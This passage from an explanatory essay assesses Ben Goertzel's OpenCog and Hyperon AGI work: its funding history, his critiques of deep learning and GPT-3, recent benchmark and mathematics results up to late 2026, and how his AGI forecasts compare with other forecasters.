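If the system scores 40 with neither mechanism, 50 with X alone, 45 with Y alone and 70 with both, the synergy is 70 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 15 points. A figure near zero would mean that the mechanisms' separate effects add up but the mechanisms do not help each other.

The proposal also shows a change of mind. In 2011 Goertzel and Wigmore used cognitive synergy to explain why a partly built AGI might do badly on every test. By 2026 Goertzel expected a good new component to improve results on many measures, even if it worsened some and the largest gains came later. That makes the design easier to test, but serious testing has not begun, and Goertzel noted that his team did not yet have the necessary set of tasks.

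### Was money the problem?

In the 2020 interview, Goertzel attributed OpenCog's slow progress to a lack of money. The traceable funding supports this explanation up to about 2017.

| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Hong Kong government grants | 2010 to 2016 | About $1.1 million | OpenCog in games, robots and conversation |
| Hong Kong loan to Aidyia, a hedge fund company | 2012 to 2014 | About $600,000 | Predicting the stock market |
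| Cisco | 2018 to 2019 | About $300,000 | Computer vision and network analysis |
| SingularityNET token sale | 2017 | About $36 million | Mainly a marketplace for AI services |
| SingularityNET grants for Hyperon | After the 2020 redesign | Over $1 million on offer | 13 research and development challenges |

The South China Morning Post reported that the Hong Kong grants totaled HK$8.9 million, or about US$1.1 million. That total is consistent with the size of the first grant, which was worth about $380,000 over two years and was OpenCog's largest funded research project at the time. LittleSis also lists Hanson Robotics and the foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein among OpenCog's main supporters. Goertzel's CV lists $100,000 from Epstein's foundation for AGI research in 2001, before OpenCog existed. The South China Morning Post found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes,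 and Goertzel told the newspaper that he wished he had never associated with Epstein and denied knowing of any illegal activity.

Novamente's consulting income is harder to count. Some of the code was useful to OpenCog, but customers were paying for their own projects, so counting all of the income as AGI funding would be unfair to Goertzel.

The Hong Kong grants came to less than 5% of the $25 million Goertzel had asked for, but they paid for a larger share of the labour he had planned. They funded teams of seven, six and seven programmers. If each team worked for two years, that makes 40 programmer-years, at roughly $28,000 each. The 2010 plan called for 33 people for five years, or 165 person-years, at an American average of $130,000 each. On that estimate, these grants alone gave OpenCog about a quarter of the planned labour, though the programmers were probably less experienced than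 the ones Goertzel had hoped to hire, and each grant tied them to a particular application.

Lack of money is a weaker defence after 2017. SingularityNET's token sale raised more than the $25 million plan would have cost, and in 2024 the organisation announced a further $53 million for computing hardware meant for AGI. Goertzel replies that SingularityNET had a different purpose, and that he could not simply give OpenCog money that buyers had paid for a marketplace. That is a reasonable objection to counting the token sale as part of OpenCog's budget. But Goertzel was SingularityNET's chief founder and chief executive, and his CV describes its purpose as both AI services and AGI research. It is unclear how much of the money reached OpenCog and Hyperon, but if little did, the shortage was partly a result of what he chose to build. In 2023 he was still joking that Hyperon would be "a far better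 funded project" if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin.

Goertzel had also once come close to the sum he wanted, when Webmind, his company of the late 1990s, raised $21 million. Webmind failed despite its large budget and team, which Goertzel blames on the technology of the time. Its failure does not refute CogPrime, because Webmind had a different software design and sold commercial products.

Critics reply that a promising design should have produced better results with the resources available. They cannot reasonably demand an AGI toddler for $1.1 million. But in 2012 a few programmers could have used a small problem to run the comparison that Goertzel proposed in 2026, and a clear positive result might have persuaded the investors who would not read 900 pages.

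The rewrite raises another doubt about the $25 million. If a donor had paid in 2010, the team would have spent the money on OpenCog Classic, which its own developers later decided to replace. The five engineers Goertzel wanted for scaling might have found the faults sooner and fixed them. If not, the donor would have paid for a larger version of software that was too slow and too hard to use.

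## Goertzel on deep learning and language models, 2011 to 2026

A reader's suggestion under the 2011 post on partial progress looks much better now than it did then. Josh Jordan asked Goertzel and Wigmore why the Hutter Prize, which goes to whoever can compress a fixed extract of Wikipedia into the smallest file, could not serve as a measure of progress. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by tinkering with the probability models in existing compressors, but that this would not lead anywhere interesting. He agreed that a human-like mind attached to a compressor would do very well, but suspected that nobody could make measurable progress between those extremes. He admitted that the argument was "hand-wavy".

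Jordan's idea was a good one, because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task. A compressor gives short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. With an ideal code, a symbol that the compressor expects with probability *p* costs:

Cost in bits = −log₂ *p*

Suppose a text begins "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". A program that gave "mat" a probability of 1/2 needs one bit to encode it, and a program that gave it 1/16 needs four. Three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The decompressor runs the same predictor on the text it has already recovered, so it can match each code to its word. Conversely, a compressor that uses three bits for a word is in effect giving it a probability of 1/8.

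Developers later built language models on this task, training a network to reduce its average error in predicting the next word or word fragment. As OpenAI's models improved at this, they also began to translate, answer questions and write simple programs, although nobody had trained them specifically for these tasks. Goertzel had doubted that such intermediate progress was feasible.

He had a stronger case about the contest itself. Its rules count the size of the decompressor, and in 2011 the extract was only 100 megabytes. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could never have won, because its 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Researchers made more progress by ignoring model size and testing the model's predictions on text it had not seen.

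### DeepMind and the limits of neural networks

In *Is Google Deep Mind Close to Achieving AGI?*, a blog post of 21 October 2015, Goertzel compared OpenCog with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He praised DeepMind's researchers but saw no results close to human-level AGI and no comprehensive plan for getting there. He estimated that DeepMind had about 100 researchers, and wrote that a well-run open-source project could bring together 500 to 1,000 academics, professionals and hobbyists, "thus far outpacing what even Google Deep Mind can do". He gave no date for AGI, and admitted that OpenCog had not yet done anything to convince an open-minded sceptic either.

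The crowd never came, so nobody knows what it would have built. This time Goertzel and his colleagues had planned to recruit it themselves rather than wait for a donor, starting with better documentation and some demonstrations in early 2016. Their failure to recruit it counts against the forecast more than a missing grant would.

His technical objection is easier to judge. DeepMind favoured neural networks that learn by reinforcement, that is, from rewards for their actions. Goertzel called this "a very limited paradigm" and thought that a system with explicit probabilistic logic, like OpenCog, had a far greater chance of being rational. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly by reinforcement, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Go is a narrow task, so the match did not settle the argument. The later history of language models is stronger evidence against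 his view. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) counts reinforcement learning among four drivers of progress. The others are training on text, giving a model more time to compute its answer, and software that lets it act as an agent.

By 2019 Goertzel expected deep learning in its existing form to stall. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, he thought developers could still do more with video, but would then meet problems that required more abstraction, and he doubted that adjusting the networks would solve them. He expected "neural-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with logic, to be very big in 2022 or 2023. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors put a lot of money into larger language models.

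### GPT-3 as a dead end

Goertzel set out his case against GPT-3 in *GPT3 -- Super-Cool but Not a Path to AGI* on 31 July 2020. He admired GPT-3 but thought it lacked "symbol grounding", the ability to connect a general idea with particular cases. For example, it could write a line of code to reverse any list, but when someone asked it to reverse 1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 4, 2, 77, it answered 10, 6, 4, 2, 77, 3, 5, 1. The correct answer starts with 77. A person would normally learn what reversing a list means before learning to program it.

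GPT-3's arithmetic was just as odd. It added two-digit numbers reliably but got only about 20% of problems with four or five digits right. Goertzel pointed out that a person given enough time should get nearly all of these right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on whether they know the method for addition. He concluded that GPT-3 had learned something that partly filled the gaps between its examples but had not learned addition, which was a sound diagnosis of that model.

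Goertzel was wrong to extend his assessment of GPT-3 to its successors. He called the architecture "obviously incapable of human-level AGI" and believed it was "well past the point of diminishing returns" for understanding, though perhaps not for some language tasks. His evidence was that test scores had risen linearly while the number of parameters grew exponentially, which he thought nobody could sustain. If every five extra points require ten times as many parameters, 20 extra points require 10,000 times as many.

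But a curve like this has no upper limit. It shows the resources needed for progress if developers change only size, and they made many other changes too. Customers were also willing to pay. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

Goertzel also wrote that recognising surface patterns "doesn’t work for math beyond the most trivial level". He noted that the successful programs in mathematics had explicit internal representations of mathematical structures. He expected AGI to need systems that understood what their own code did in specific cases and could calculate far beyond the examples they had seen. These were fair demands, but he was wrong that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, could not make progress toward meeting them.

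AI tools also changed how Goertzel worked. In a later interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he said he had used AI to make about ten small programs before breakfast to test versions of an algorithm he had invented. Each would once have taken him half a day, so he had done about a week's prototyping. He still described the tools as "not remotely AGI".

### What neural networks can do in December 2026

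Systems built around neural networks now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, around the time Shapira interviewed Goertzel, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September, another of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize, and OpenAI published the solution. GPT-6 Astra, the company's public model, then helped turn the proof into a form a computer could check. Todd notes that when AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, their median forecast for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

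They can also learn unfamiliar tasks, which bears on another of Goertzel's 2011 comments. In the thread with Jordan, he described a test that might be hard to pass with a program built only to pass it. Judges would watch each system learn a wide variety of tasks that nobody had announced in advance. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly until they were nearly complete, and then improve suddenly.

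ARC-AGI-3 is a partial version of that test. It puts a system in unfamiliar simulated environments, where the system must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. The test covers a much narrower range of tasks than Goertzel had in mind, and its makers warn that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI. But a language model made the kind of leap that he had expected from a nearly complete AGI design.

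These results also bear on *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), his longest critique of language models. He argued that developers could not reach human-level AGI by gradually improving these models with any realistic amount of computing power. He called the models "closed-scope" because they could do only the kinds of task that people had already demonstrated on the internet, though these covered far more than any one person could do. He found their commonsense ethical reasoning surprisingly good, but listed seven groups of weaknesses.

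| Weakness listed in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and poor grounding | Better where a program or proof checker can test the answer, but not cured |
| Limited models of the world | Much better in simulated environments |
| Very limited theory of mind (working out what others think) | Unclear, since tests of maths and software do not measure it |
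| Limited multi-step reasoning | Largely overcome in mathematics |
| Banality and lack of creativity | Hard to defend in mathematics, still arguable elsewhere |
| Lack of self-direction | Agents do long tasks alone, but people usually set the goals |
| Basic computational limits | Developers partly avoid them with tools and longer computation |

The Navier–Stokes proof is particularly hard to reconcile with the closed-scope argument, because the internet contained no solution for the model to copy. Goertzel could reply that the model recombined known methods, and that inventing a new branch of mathematics would be a better test of creativity. That test is reasonable, but few mathematicians would pass it.

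Other results support his view that these systems are still uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of AI agents.

### Does the language model deserve the credit?

In Goertzel's defence, today's leading systems are more than language models. He told Shapira that a model working on software or mathematics runs in a loop with a code interpreter or a proof checker, which ties its output to reality in a way the model alone cannot. He also pointed to some 600,000 lines of code leaked from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and called them "neural-symbolic hackery". Poor memory was one of his main complaints about language models, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit his argument, since the same model did far better when the surrounding software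 preserved its reasoning.

He also thinks these additions are not enough. Developers train a model and then freeze it, whereas a brain keeps changing as it thinks. If they simply kept training the model on new material, it would tend to lose what it had learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Goertzel expects a solution to require better learning algorithms as well as larger computers.

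On the other side, a proof checker reduces the model's mistakes by rejecting bad proofs, but it depends on the model to produce the proofs. The number of lines in Claude Code does not measure how much that code contributes to the system's intelligence. The software that raised Astra's score preserved the model's own reasoning, not conclusions from a separate logic engine.

Goertzel's own definitions make it harder for him to claim these systems as support. His 2023 paper classed a hybrid system as a language model if a language model coordinated the other parts and interacted with the user, which is how most of today's agents work. Their success shows that his opponents' approach could advance much further than he thought, though it does not refute the paper, which was about reaching human-level AGI. No OpenCog-type design has competed with them on these tests, and his own OmegaClaw relies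 on a language model for most of its ability.

He has conceded some of this. In early 2024 he told Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that transformers might make up 20% of an eventual AGI, "not 90% but also not 1%". He also thought that AI short of AGI might make 80% to 95% of human jobs obsolete, because most work repeats what somebody has done before. He had not quite foreseen this, because he had assumed that such a broad economic effect would require AGI.

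People disagree about whether AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society objected that neither had specified a definition or a test, and that researchers had no generally accepted test. It also pointed out that a different model had found the Navier–Stokes proof, so Astra should not get credit for it. These objections are fair, but the lack of an agreed test will also make Goertzel's dates hard to judge.

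### His dates since 2019

Goertzel gave Rutt a much wider range in 2019 than he had in his early forecasts. He narrowed it after ChatGPT's release, first in SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) and then in his interviews with Koetsier, TechRadar and Shapira.

| Made | Forecast for human-level AGI | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 to 30 years | 2024 to 2049 |
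| July 2023 | 3 to 7 years | 2026 to 2030 |
| Early 2024 | 3 to 8 years | 2027 to 2032 |
| Late 2024 | 3 to 5 years | 2027 to 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | 2029, possibly 2027 or 2032 | 2027 to 2032 |

In early 2024 he gave the same range of years until human-level AI as he had in December 2005, so his predicted dates had moved back by about 18 years. Since 2023, though, the implied dates have stayed centred on 2028 to 2030. His definition was also fairly demanding, as he told Koetsier that he meant the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day".

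The newer forecasts have no funding condition. When Shapira reminded him of his early talks, in which he promised AGI in ten years "if we really, really try", Goertzel said the species "certainly didn't" try then but was trying now, with trillion-dollar companies working on AGI. If 2032 passes without human-level AGI, he will not be able to blame a general lack of effort, though he could still say the money was spent on the wrong designs.

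In *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), the neurologist Steven Novella criticised the forecast as Goertzel had defended it in a talk. Goertzel relied on the recent growth of narrow AI, Ray Kurzweil's general rule of exponential progress, and his own work on Hyperon. Novella thought the first two were a single argument, which was weak because many technologies stall. Airliners, for example, have not got faster in 50 years. He found Hyperon more interesting but saw no evidence that linking many narrow systems would produce a general one, and guessed that AGI was 20 to 30 years away. His doubts about Hyperon have held up better than his doubts about extrapolation, since AI has not stalled so far.

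Other forecasters mostly expect AGI later than Goertzel does. As of February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020, their median forecast was about 50 years away.

The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) were more cautious, partly because the institute set a stricter standard. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. This implies a rough overall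 chance of 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25).

Those experts may be underestimating the pace of progress, as they have before. In the same survey, their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, in May, the evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

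In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found the same pattern. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

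This is a reason to take dates around 2029 more seriously than most researchers did when Goertzel first gave them. But Todd mainly scored forecasts about benchmarks and revenue, and he had correctly expected little effect on overall employment by now. Forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics could still be right about how long AI will take to outperform professionals in every office job.
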